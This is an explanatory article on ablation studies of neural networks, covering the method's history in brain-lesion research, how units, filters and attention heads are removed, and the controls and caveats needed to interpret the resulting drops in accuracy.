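# Removing Layers and Neurons to Explain a Neural Network: How Ablation Works and What It Shows About Capacity and Redundancy

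## What ablation is and what people infer from it

In neural network research, ablation means removing or disabling part of a trained network to measure the effect. A researcher switches off some of the network's components, runs the same task again and compares the results with those of the intact network. Researchers use the difference as evidence of which components carry which information, how much the network can lose without harm, and whether it is bigger than it had to be. The idea comes from experiments on animal brains in the early nineteenth century. Researchers now apply it to networks ranging from digit classifiers with a few dozen units to language models with tens of billions of weights.

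### The parts of a network

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through a series of layers. The small example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has two inputs, one output, and two hidden layers between them, the first with three neurons and the second with two. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the products, usually with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A popular one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Since every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the example has 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 weights.

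A unit is one neuron with all its weights, but papers do not always distinguish units from weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, remove single weights but call each one a "weight-level neuron", a term they explain. Setting one of these weights to zero cuts one connection, while removing a unit from the first hidden layer of the example cuts four, two leading into it and two leading out.

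Many networks that process images use convolutional layers, where the unit is a filter. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, that slides across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Its output is a map, called a channel, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, and removing the filter removes the whole map.

Deep networks often have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer computes f(x) from its input x, the next layer then receives x + f(x) instead of f(x) alone. If a researcher disables the layer by setting f(x) to zero, the next layer still receives x, whereas without the residual connection it would receive only zeros.

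Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of training examples. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training, so 40 right out of 50 is 80%. A network that does well on its training data and markedly worse on new data has overfitted. Capacity is the range of functions that an architecture can be trained to compute. The example network, with its 14 weights, can compute only fairly simple functions of two inputs, and a wider one could compute more. A trained network computes only one of the functions in its architecture's range, and may not need all its units to do so.

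### From brain lesions to networks

The word "ablation" comes from the Latin for "carried away", and the method comes from physiology. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* (Verma and Kumar, 2022) recounts its history. In the late eighteenth century, the anatomist Franz Gall proposed that separate regions of the brain do separate jobs, and the French physician Pierre Flourens set out to test this by removing parts of animals' brains. The animals lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and motor function and judgement without the cerebrum. Flourens's instruments were too crude for small, precise lesions, and he concluded that cognitive functions are spread over the whole cerebrum. Later, Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had understood speech but could say only "tan", found damage in the left frontal lobe, and sided with Gall.

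Gall distrusted the method. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* reports that he asked how anyone could know that the effects of a removal stayed within the removed area, and denied that a lost function shows the missing part to be solely responsible for it. Comparing two lesions partly answers him. If a patient with damage to region A loses one ability, that is a single dissociation, and perhaps the ability is just easily disrupted. If another patient, with damage to region B, loses a different ability and keeps the first, the two cases form a double dissociation. Verma and Kumar regard that as better grounds for thinking that the functions occupy separate places. Nineteenth-century researchers also disagreed about why brains so often keep working after damage. Some supposed that a near-duplicate region, usually in the opposite hemisphere, took over; others thought that regions with different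 functions could take on new ones. Researchers who study neural networks now have both arguments in almost the same form.

Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, credit the first use of the term "ablation" for technical systems to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Newell used it in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding programs, which combined several sources of knowledge. Engineers had built each component, but nobody knew how much each contributed to the whole, and removing one was a practical way to find out. This requires a system that degrades gracefully, because if a program crashes whenever anything is missing, every part looks equally vital.

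Neural networks pose a harder problem than Newell's programs did, because no engineer assigns the units their jobs. For that reason, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen went back to the neuroscientists' version of the method in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018). They studied a network that steers a robot as it moves a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. They trained the network from scratch five times. In each copy they divided one late layer into ten groups of neighbouring neurons, set all the weights and biases to zero in one group at a time, and recorded how the steering commands changed on 24 images. The 50 profiles of change fell into six clusters, each with members from at least four of the five copies. Removing groups in one cluster, for instance, pushed the robot's commands strongly to the right. Lillian and colleagues concluded that the network, like a brain, has localised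 functions and resists damage, since no single removal wiped out an action.

The evidence for this is modest. The clusters scored 0.309 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation, the division into ten groups was arbitrary, and the experiment compared commands on still images rather than success at the wire task. But it set out a research programme, which Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) extended to image classifiers in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, and Hütten and colleagues extended to transformers that detect objects.

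### Three practices that share a name or a tool

Most machine-learning papers use "ablation study" in a different sense, which Google defines as removing a feature or component and then retraining the model without it. In Google's example, a classifier trained on ten features reaches 88% precision. If a new one trained on nine of them reaches only 55%, the tenth was probably important. Researchers use such studies to support design choices. Lillian and colleagues remark that this kind of study resembles a parameter search more than a biological ablation, and Hütten and colleagues note that researchers often run one to justify a module they have already decided to add.

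Training a network without a component can give a different picture of the component's importance than damaging it after training. DETR is a network that finds objects in pictures and draws boxes around them. Its encoder processes the image before a decoder proposes the boxes. When DETR's designers trained the network without the encoder's blocks, it lost 3.9 points of mean average precision, a standard detection score. From this and similar results, Hütten and colleagues expected the encoder to be the least sensitive part of the trained network. They then zeroed a random half of the weights in the encoder's attention matrices, with no retraining. The score for how well the boxes fit fell by 39 points and the score for naming the objects by 29, the largest drops for any part of DETR they tested. The two experiments used different metrics, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable,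 but the encoder was the most sensitive part tested rather than the least. A network trained without an encoder can learn to compensate during training, while a network damaged afterwards has no chance to adjust unless it is retrained.

Pruning, the third practice, removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes it as common to start deep networks with many neurons and prune up to 90% of them. The operation can be identical to ablation, with the same code setting the removed parts to zero. But someone pruning looks for the parts that matter least, commonly the smallest weights, while someone ablating to explain a network has as much reason to remove the parts that matter most. Findings from one practice can still be useful in the other. Meyes and colleagues, for example, found four units in a layer of 20 whose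 removal did little harm, and named them as candidates for pruning. Hütten and colleagues therefore seem too strict in considering the aims so different that comparing results makes little sense.

### The procedure

An ablation meant to explain a trained network goes through these steps:

1. Measure the intact network on test data, overall and for each class of input, and save a copy of its weights.
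2. Remove something. The simplest way is to set a unit's incoming weights to zero. Its bias has to go too, or the unit may keep emitting a constant. There are alternatives to zero, such as the component's average output, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes.
3. Measure again on the same test data, with no training in between. The drop is accuracy before minus accuracy after, in percentage points. If the network had 80% of its answers right and now has 72%, the drop is 8 points.
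4. Restore the weights from the saved copy and repeat with the next unit, or leave the first one out and remove more. The second course is cumulative ablation, and gives a curve of performance against the share removed.
5. Optionally, train the damaged network further. Chen and colleagues use a mask that holds the removed weights at zero during this stage; without one, training could simply grow them back.
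6. After any such recovery training, measure performance once more, and compare the surviving weights with the saved copy to see which of them moved and how far.

The performance drop in step 3 describes the network as it was when training ended, while performance after recovery training, in step 6, shows what the remaining parts can learn to do with more data and time.

### Four inferences and what each one assumes

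Researchers first use ablation to locate features. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class but not the others, they infer that the unit carries features of that class. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the two-way version of this test to the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In every domain of ability, removing neurons associated with that domain lowered accuracy more than removing neurons associated with others, with all three methods of disabling them. The inference assumes that accuracy fell because the unit's information was missing. But accuracy might also fall because later layers received values unlike any in training, a version of Gall's worry about neighbouring tissue. The inference also assumes that the test isolates one ability, which psychologists have long found hard to arrange even for people.

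If the drop is small, people draw the opposite conclusion, that the part is redundant. *AI Mental Models* (2026) describes a network that combines the outputs of five internal states. Removing the fourth state after training cut the correlation on test data from 0.85 to 0.26. Removing the third changed it by less than 0.001, so the paper calls that state "functionally redundant". Strictly, redundancy means that two or more parts can each do the same job. A part can also be dispensable because it does no job, or because the test data never require its job. Inferring redundancy from the lack of a drop therefore assumes that another part is doing the missing part's job.

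If removing a large share of a network's units barely lowers its accuracy, the network may be larger than its task needs. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) makes a related inference by using accuracy losses to gauge capacity. The experimenters removed random selections of units from a convolutional classifier 100 times and averaged the change in accuracy for each class. Class 7 lost the most and class 3 the least, so they concluded that the network had devoted much more of its capacity to class 7. "Capacity" there means a share of one trained network. To conclude that the architecture is too large, one must also assume that a network that can run on fewer units could have learned the task with fewer. That assumption is doubtful in a small example from the 2019 textbook, where only 49.1% of networks with two hidden neurons learned a simple task within 10,000 training steps, while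 larger networks pruned down to two succeeded much more often.

The last inference is that the network has overfitted, and it comes in two forms. In the first, removing units raises test accuracy, and the researcher concludes that those units had fitted peculiarities of the training data. *Refining the Structure of Neural Networks Using Matrix Conditioning* (2019) applies this reasoning to a digit classifier with 600 neurons per hidden layer. The classifier reached 98.3% accuracy on test data, which the paper attributes to overfitting, and removing neurons and retraining improved it. The second form starts from reliance on particular units. Meyes and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that networks that memorise their training set contain more class-selective units, which respond mainly to a single class, than networks that generalise well. Both forms draw a conclusion about the gap between training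 and test performance, which a change in test accuracy alone does not measure. The researcher has to assume that training accuracy stayed high or measure it before and after the removal.

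## A complete ablation study from start to finish

In an early study from 2019, Meyes and colleagues followed almost every step of this procedure on two very different networks. One recognizes handwritten digits and is small enough to ablate one unit at a time. The other, VGG-19, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers removed its filters in groups and then retrained what was left.

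### The digit classifier

The digit classifier takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 inputs. It has a first hidden layer of 20 units, a second of 10, and ten outputs, one for each digit. The digit with the highest output is the network's answer. The intact network was right 94.6% of the time. Larger networks do better on this task. A convolutional network that the same group trained a year later, for *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, reached 99.0%.

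The network has 784 × 20 + 20 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 15,980 weights, and 15,680 of them lead into the first hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, about 5% of the total. The network has no residual connections, so all information about an image must pass through these 20 units to reach the later layers.

Removing the units one at a time affected accuracy very unevenly. Without unit 12, accuracy fell by 44.5 points, to 50.1%, with the largest losses on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The standard test set for this task has 10,000 images, so this drop means 4,450 more wrong answers. Without unit 19, the losses were mostly on the digit 1. Removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, or 140 images. Without unit 3, the network became better at recognising the digit 5.

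Removing unit 12 hurt accuracy most on 1, 4, 7 and 9, but the unit also matters for other digits. Those four make up only about 42% of the test images, so misreading every one of them would have lowered accuracy by less than 42 points, and the actual drop was 44.5. People usually write 1, 4, 7 and 9 with one long, roughly vertical stroke, so unit 12 may detect such strokes. That is a guess, because the experiment recorded which answers went wrong and not what the unit responds to.

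The improvement on the digit 5 also has two possible explanations. Unit 3 may have raised the output for some other digit when the image showed a 5, so that removing it made the correct output the highest. Or the damaged network may predict 5 more often, which would raise its accuracy on fives but create new errors on other digits. A table of true digits against predicted digits distinguishes the two cases, because it shows how many images of other digits the network now classifies as 5. The same group later found that removing certain units from a network that classifies pictures of clothing also improved accuracy on one class. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* suggests on this basis that ablation could raise a trained network's accuracy above its original level. Showing this would require a gain over all classes together, and a gain on one class is weaker evidence.

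### Removing two units at once

Meyes and colleagues then removed units in pairs. Twenty units make 190 possible pairs, and for each pair there is a simple comparison to make. Write D(a) for the drop after removing unit a, D(b) for the drop after removing unit b, and D(a,b) for the drop after removing both. The excess is

D(a,b) − D(a) − D(b).

If the two units contribute to accuracy independently, the excess should be near zero. In an invented example, removing one unit lowers accuracy by 2 points, removing the other lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 9. The excess is then 4 points, a loss that could not be found by removing the units one at a time.

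The researchers found pairs of units where removing both reduced performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. They took this as a sign of redundancy, because it suggested that either unit could do the job when the other was missing. That interpretation is disputable, since two small disturbances can also add up to a wrong answer when the units share no job.

Accuracy also has a floor, which limits what the comparison can detect. A network that guesses among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so the largest drop one would normally expect here is about 85 points. Removing unit 12 alone lowers accuracy by more than half that amount. This leaves less room for an excess to show in a pair that includes unit 12 than in a pair of units that each lower accuracy by only a point or two when removed. Finding no excess in a pair with unit 12 would therefore mean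 little.

### Comparing weights before and after training

Ablation requires a separate test run for each unit or pair of units. Meyes and colleagues also asked whether they could identify the important units from the weights alone. Each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, which are random at the start and change during training. For each unit, the researchers compared the weights before and after training using the Mann-Whitney test, a standard way to check whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another.

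The test pairs every starting weight with every trained weight and counts the pairs in which the trained weight is larger. If the starting weights were −1, 0 and 1 and the trained weights were 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the trained weight would be larger in 8 of the 9 pairs. With 784 weights on each side, there are 614,656 pairs. If training has not shifted the weights up or down, the trained weight should be larger in about half of them. The further the share is from half, the less plausible it is that chance alone produced the difference.

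Removing a unit tended to hurt the classifier more if the unit's incoming weights had changed more by this measure. To check whether this was specific to one network, the researchers trained the classifier 20 times, which gave them 400 units to compare. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* later summed up the finding: a unit's importance depends both on how large its weights are and on how far their distribution changed during training.

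This is the best-replicated result in the study, but the 400 units are not independent observations, because the 20 units in each network learn together. If one unit takes over much of the computation, less is left for the others. The test can also miss changes in the weights. If training raises half of a unit's weights and lowers the other half by similar amounts, the trained weight is still the larger one in about half the pairs, even though every weight has changed. The result therefore covers only one kind of weight change in one small architecture, and other evidence is needed to tell whether weight change tracks importance more widely.

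Retraining starts from different random weights each time, so unit 12 in one network may not do the same job as unit 12 in the next. Results from the 400 units can therefore support a claim about units in general, but they cannot confirm what unit 12 did in the original network.

### Removing groups of filters from VGG-19

VGG-19 is a far larger network, with 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, which defines the network for a widely used programming library, lists 143,678,248 adjustable numbers for the version discussed here. The convolutional layers contain 5,504 filters, and removing them individually would probably show little in the layers that have 512 each. Meyes and colleagues instead removed groups of similar filters from one layer at a time,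 taking out 1, 5, 10 or 25% of that layer's filters.

Removing similar filters together tests whether the network needs the pattern they detect. If ten filters in a layer respond to much the same pattern, removing one leaves nine that can stand in for it, so performance will drop only slightly even if the pattern is essential. Removing all ten eliminates the layer's response to that pattern. However, a large drop could then be due to either the number of filters removed or their similarity.

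Two layers, numbered 33 and 46 in the study, were especially sensitive. The numbers come from the program code, which counts the small operations between the 16 convolutional layers as well as the layers themselves. In PyTorch's definition, each convolutional layer takes up three places in the list: the filters, batch normalisation (which rescales their outputs) and ReLU. A pooling step, which shrinks the maps, takes up one more place after the second, fourth, eighth, twelfth and sixteenth convolutional layers. Counting starts at zero, so the filters of the 11th convolutional layer are at place 33 and those of the 15th at 46. These numbers apply only to VGG-19 with batch normalisation. In the version without it, place 33 holds a ReLU and the list ends before 46.

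The same ratio means very different numbers of filters at different depths, as this table shows, with the counts rounded to whole filters.

| Convolutional layers | Numbers in the code | Filters in each | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0, 3 | 64 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 3–4 | 7, 10 | 128 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 32 |
| 5–8 | 14, 17, 20, 23 | 256 | 3 | 13 | 26 | 64 |
| 9–16 | 27, 30, 33, 36, 40, 43, 46, 49 | 512 | 5 | 26 | 51 | 128 |

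Layers 33 and 46 both have 512 filters, as do the six other layers in the bottom row, so the number of filters removed cannot explain why these two stood out from their neighbours. The similarity of the filters within each group might explain it, since groups of the same size could contain near-duplicates in one layer and quite different filters in another.

The study also found the opposite in one layer, where removing 25% of the filters instead of 10% hardly made a difference. In a layer of 512 filters, that means removing another 77. Meyes and colleagues interpreted results like this as redundancy, though the additional filters may have contributed little in the first place.

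Setting a filter's weights and bias to zero may not silence it, because the code applies batch normalisation before ReLU. In normal use, batch normalisation subtracts the filter's average output recorded during training, divides by the recorded spread, then multiplies by one learned number and adds another. This turns the zero into a constant, and if the constant is positive, it passes through ReLU to the next layer. The experiment then replaces the filter's map with a uniform value, which differs from filter to filter. To silence the filter completely, a researcher has to zero the two learned numbers as well or set the channel to zero after ReLU.

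### Recovery training

Up to this point, the damaged networks had been tested without further training. In the last part of the study, Meyes and colleagues trained the damaged VGG-19 further on its original task, with part of the network frozen. Training does not change the weights in a frozen layer.

The explanation for a recovery in accuracy depends on whether the damaged layer is frozen. If it is, its empty filters stay empty, and any improvement must come from other layers learning to use the remaining channels better. If training can change the damaged layer, its remaining filters may take over what the removed ones did. Without a mask to keep the empty filters at zero, they may also learn new weights, and accuracy then no longer measures how well the network does without them.

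Within one epoch of retraining, which is one pass through the training images, the network's accuracy recovered to less than 1 point below the original. One epoch is a lot of retraining here because ImageNet, the collection of photographs used, has 1.3 million training images, and the network adjusted its weights thousands of times while processing them.

Meyes and colleagues then repeated the cycle, removing 25% of the filters, retraining, and removing 25% again. They drew the filters with replacement, so a filter that was already gone could come up again in a later round. Without replacement, four rounds of 25% would have emptied the layer. With replacement, a filter has a 75% chance of escaping each round, and its chance of surviving six rounds is 0.75 multiplied by itself six times:

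0.75⁶ ≈ 0.178.

The expected share of surviving filters therefore falls from 75% after the first round to 56%, 42%, 32%, 24% and finally about 18%. After the last round, the retrained network's accuracy was less than 4 percentage points below the original.

The 18% figure is an expected value that assumes each round's choice is independent of the earlier ones. If the same groups of similar filters came up repeatedly, more than 18% would survive. The figure also describes only one layer. In a layer of 512 filters, about 91 survive, and the roughly 421 lost are less than 8% of the filters in the whole network. The other 15 convolutional layers keep all their filters, though one of them receives fewer useful channels as input.

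Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, removed random filters from every convolutional layer of VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19 with 13 convolutional layers. They started with the last layer, retrained for one epoch after cutting each layer, and trained the whole network further at the end. The intact network scored 69%. After retraining, it scored 65.0% with 25% of the filters removed from every layer, 56.9% with 50% removed, and 41.5% with 75% removed. Removing a quarter of every layer therefore lowered VGG-16's score about as much as removing four-fifths of one layer lowered VGG-19's, and removing three-quarters of every layer lowered it by 27.5 points. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differ, but the small final gap in the 2019 study clearly does not mean that VGG-19 could lose four-fifths of the filters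 in every layer with as little effect.

In the same experiment, besides removing filters at random, Mittal and colleagues ranked them by six measures of importance and removed the lowest-ranked. The best measure, the summed absolute size of a filter's weights, beat random choice by only 1.7 to 2.4 points after retraining, and three of the six did worse than random at every ratio. Mittal and colleagues concluded that networks recover because they can adapt through training, rather than because the removed filters were unimportant. If that holds for VGG-19 too, its recovery gives little information about the particular groups of similar filters that Meyes and colleagues removed.

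The later paper *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration* (Moore, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) ran the same cycle under tighter conditions, using a network similar to VGG-19 as a model of a degenerating visual system. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights throughout the network, as single weights instead of filters, and the removed weights were explicitly held at zero. The first round reduced accuracy on a ten-class task from 93.7% to 10.0%, the level of guessing, and three epochs of training brought it back to 92.4%. After 15 rounds, with 96.5% of the weights gone, accuracy still recovered to 77.6%. These figures are averages over ten repetitions with different random choices. Because the removed weights could not return, this is firmer evidence that the surviving parts of such a network can relearn most of the task.

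### The authors' inferences beside the measurements

Meyes and colleagues drew four main conclusions. The table lists each one with the result that supports it and a control that would strengthen the evidence.

| Inference | What the study measured | Control it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Specific parts of a network represent specific features of the data | Class-by-class drops after removing single units from one digit classifier, and sensitive layers in VGG-19 | Random groups of filters, equal in number to the similar ones |
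| Some representations are redundant, which makes the network robust | Pairs with a joint drop above the sum of the single drops, and a VGG-19 layer that lost little between 10% and 25% | A test of whether the surviving parts carry the same information as the removed ones |
| A unit's weights reveal its importance | A link between weight change and drop across 400 units in 20 networks | The same comparison in a larger network |
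| Damaged networks can recover through training | A gap of less than 1 point after one round and less than 4 after repeated rounds | A mask that demonstrably keeps the removed filters at zero, and repeated runs |

The group itself later qualified the first inference. For *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes and three colleagues trained the same convolutional architecture on three sets of images: the digits, handwritten Japanese characters, and the pictures of clothing. They made 100 random removals, each from a single layer. Removing up to 40% of a layer's units changed accuracy only marginally, so they reported the results at 50%. Even then, the damage varied between classes. In one ablation of the first layer, the network for Japanese characters lost 30.9 points of accuracy on one class and 0.4 on another.

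So the unevenness between classes extended beyond the small digit classifier and hand-picked groups of filters. But the group no longer considered the drop enough to measure a unit's importance. They concluded that the strength of a unit's response and its selectivity for one class were not enough alone either. They also acknowledged that removing single units cannot distinguish a unit that is important in itself from one that merely lies on an important path through the network.

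That objection applies to unit 12. Its output goes to all ten units in the second hidden layer, so part of the 44.5-point drop may come from the unfamiliar sums those units compute when unit 12's output is set to zero. If replacing its output with its average instead of zero still lowered accuracy by more than 40 points, that would be much stronger evidence that the network depends on what unit 12 computes.

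The study compared the retrained network with the original, which had no additional training. A better comparison for the recovery result would be an undamaged copy trained for the same extra epochs. That copy might have improved a little, which would mean the damage lowered accuracy by more than the reported gap, or it might have got slightly worse, which would mean the damage lowered it by less. The final gap was less than 4 points, so a shift of even 1 point would change the estimate noticeably. A second useful comparison is a network built with only 91 filters in the affected layer and trained in full from the start. If it matched the accuracy of the intact VGG-19, the smaller layer would be big enough for the task, and the remaining gap would be a result of the damage and the short retraining.

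## Setting up the ablation: what to remove, how much, and what to put in its place

Several doubts about the 2019 study come from choices Meyes and colleagues made before running any test. They removed groups of similar filters but no random groups for comparison, took out at most 25% of a layer at a time, and set the removed filters to zero. Anyone who ablates a network has to decide what to remove, how much of it, and what to put in its place, and later experiments show that each decision can change the conclusion.

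### The size of the part

A researcher can remove a single weight, a unit, a whole layer or something in between. In transformers, the networks behind most language models, a common choice is the attention head. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately with ordinary neurons. The attention block contains several heads that run in parallel.

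Ablating smaller parts gives a more detailed picture but takes more test runs. Testing every attention head in BERT, an early language model, takes 144 runs, one per head (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, 2026). There are far more neurons than heads. The five small language models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each. Researchers therefore usually estimate each neuron's importance first and ablate only those with the highest scores.

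The size of the parts removed can also determine the conclusion. For six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, Li and Subramani used an automatic score to pick the parts most responsible for the answers and set them to zero. They did this first with heads and whole MLP blocks, and separately with single neurons. With heads and blocks, removing the parts picked for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing the parts picked for other tasks. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. When they used a second score, the differences were 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 for neurons.

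If you test only heads and blocks, the tasks appear to share the same parts, but if you test only neurons, they don't. Both results can hold because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so tasks that use different neurons can still need the same block. A drawback of testing neurons is that the selection varies much more between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani picked parts separately for each example of a task and kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. The recurring parts typically made up 88.6% of the heads and blocks picked for a single example, but only 3.9% of the neurons.

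It is also easy to remove the wrong thing. An attention block places its heads' outputs side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Suppose two heads output 3 and 5, and the mixing step produces their sum, 8, and their difference, −2. Removing the first head before the mixing step changes these results to 5 and −5. Setting the first result to zero after the mixing step instead gives 0 and −2, which only partly removes each head's contribution.

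Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. The faulty and correct measurements of the heads' effects had almost no correlation (0.057, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

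### The ablation ratio

Testing a single ablation ratio gives only one point on a curve, which may be uninformative because the network can lose almost nothing at a low ratio and fail at a high one whatever the researcher removes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama removed units from the attention blocks of an image classifier in steps of 10%. At 90%, accuracy had fallen from 80.3% to 0.5% or less with every method they compared, too low for a meaningful comparison.

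Hütten and colleagues studied DETR and two later object detectors, Deformable DETR and DINO. They divided the attention matrices into strips of 32 weights and zeroed a random 5, 15, 30 or 50% of the strips in all of a component's blocks at once. They repeated this for 100 random selections at each percentage. The intact DETR scored 70.4 for the fit of its boxes (localisation) and 85.2 for naming the objects (classification).

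Besides the encoder's attention, they tested three parts of DETR's decoder. The query embeddings are learned starting values, one for each candidate object. Self-attention lets the candidates exchange information, and cross-attention lets them read from the encoder's description of the image. The table shows the average effect of removing half of each part.

| Part of DETR | Localisation, points | Classification, points |
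|---|---|---|
| Encoder attention | −39 | −29 |
| Decoder cross-attention | −26 | Stable up to 30%, lower at 50% |
| Query embeddings | −9 | About −5 |
| Decoder self-attention | Almost no change | Slight gain |

Cross-attention shows why it is necessary to test several removal ratios. It seems to matter only for localisation when 30% is removed, but for both localisation and classification when 50% is removed. The query embeddings are an even clearer example. In Deformable DETR, removing just 5% of them lowered localisation by about 6 points, but removing 50% lowered it by about as much as in DETR, so a test at 50% alone would have made the two networks look alike.

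The encoder's attention was about half as sensitive to ablation in Deformable DETR as in DETR, and removing it from DINO caused only minor losses. Hütten and colleagues also removed 30% from one block at a time. In Deformable DETR's encoder, only the last block had a large effect, lowering localisation by 3.6 points, while in DINO almost no single block had a large effect.

Some removals improved classification. In DETR, removing 30% of the cross-attention in the fourth decoder block raised the score by 1.3 points. But the score counted only detections that the researchers could match to a real object. A damaged detector may lose the hardest objects first, which would raise its score even if it were no better at naming objects. The evidence for a real improvement is stronger for DINO's query embeddings. Removing all of them raised classification by 1.15 points and left localisation unchanged.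 Hütten and colleagues then trained DINO again with these embeddings fixed at zero. It scored 86.9 for classification, against 85.5 for a copy trained normally, though its localisation was about half a point lower.

The same ratio removes different amounts from parts of different sizes, as the VGG-19 experiment showed for filters. DETR has only 100 query embeddings, so removing half of them removes far fewer parameters than removing half of the encoder's attention matrices. Removing an equal ratio from each part shows what share each can lose, while removing an equal number of units shows how much a typical unit in each matters. If removing 10% of the units lowers accuracy by 5 points in both a 500-unit layer and a 250-unit layer, the layers are equally sensitive by ratio. But the first lost 50 units and the second lost 25, so each unit in the narrower layer matters twice as much on average.

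When the ratio applies to the whole network, the researcher also has to divide it among the layers. In *SAFER*, Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023) estimate each layer's sensitivity from the scores of its weights, use that estimate to set the layer's ratio, and scale the ratios so that the total matches the target. They tried several ways of combining the weights' scores into one score per layer, and summing worked worst. A wide layer gets a larger sum just because it has more weights, so the scores need to be corrected for width.

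### Choosing the units, and a control to compare them with

Removing units at random is the simplest method, and it shows how much a typical share of the layer matters. A single random draw may include an especially important unit, so researchers average over many draws. The uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. If the drop in performance varies between draws with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 3 draws has a standard error of 5/√3, or about 2.9 points, and the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.5 points. Hütten and colleagues chose 100 draws after checking how the spread of their results changed with the number of draws. Pochinkov and colleagues used three, which is enough to detect only large differences.

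A researcher can find out which units matter by ranking them by a score and removing those at the top or bottom. The score may be the drop in performance from removing each unit alone, or a faster estimate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* estimates each neuron's effect using pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. It multiplies the difference in the neuron's output between the two problems by the rate at which the model's answer changes with that output. The experimenters removed the top 0.1% of neurons to check the estimates. They repeated the analysis with shares from 0.05% to 5%, and the pattern of results stayed the same.

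However, different scores can pick different parts. Li and Subramani compared two scores and found that their selections of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. The selections that one of these scores made for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56. A ranking therefore needs to be confirmed by an ablation with a control.

The control for removing selected components is to remove the same number at random. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems by about 41%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Without the second figure, we couldn't tell whether removing any five heads would have lowered the score as much.

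A good control also matches the kind of part removed. Li and Subramani drew theirs from outside the selected set, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They then computed

(accuracy after removing the control − accuracy after removing the selected parts) ÷ accuracy of the intact model.

If the model scores 80% intact, 60% after the control parts are removed and 30% after the selected parts are removed, the result is (60 − 30) ÷ 80 = 0.375. A result near zero means the selected parts mattered no more than others of the same kind. Matching the control by layer is also important, because early layers are often more sensitive than late ones. Removing a set of early units would then lower the score more than removing a control set drawn from the whole network, even if those units mattered no more than others in their layers.

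Huang used both kinds of control. Four of the five heads with the largest effects on the copying task were in the first two layers of GPT-2 small. Huang therefore drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and 1,000 more with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. If k of B random sets have an effect at least as large as the selected set, the probability of such a result by chance is about

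p = (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1).

None of the 1,000 sets came close in either case, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. With only 19 random sets, p could not have gone below 1/20, or 0.05. The 1,000 sets required no extra test runs, because Huang had already measured each head separately and only had to average the results. For the same reason, the experiment does not show what happens when all five heads are missing at once.

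Huang selected the heads on 100 examples and measured their effects on another 100. The five largest of 144 noisy measurements are large partly by luck, so measuring the effect on the same examples would exaggerate it. The heads ranked almost identically on both sets, so the selection was reliable here.

A final control is to test the same ablation on a second task. Removing the five heads hurt copying somewhat more than arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker when Huang repeated the test with 500 examples (p = 0.274). So although the heads matter for copying, there is no good evidence that their role is specific to it. Huang measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can fall even when the model's answer is already wrong. Accuracy would not have worked because GPT-2 small gets every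 arithmetic problem wrong even when intact.

### Cumulative ablation curves

Removing units cumulatively in order of score tests the whole ranking at once. If the score reflects importance, removing the lowest-ranked units first should do less damage than removing units at random, and removing the highest-ranked first should do more.

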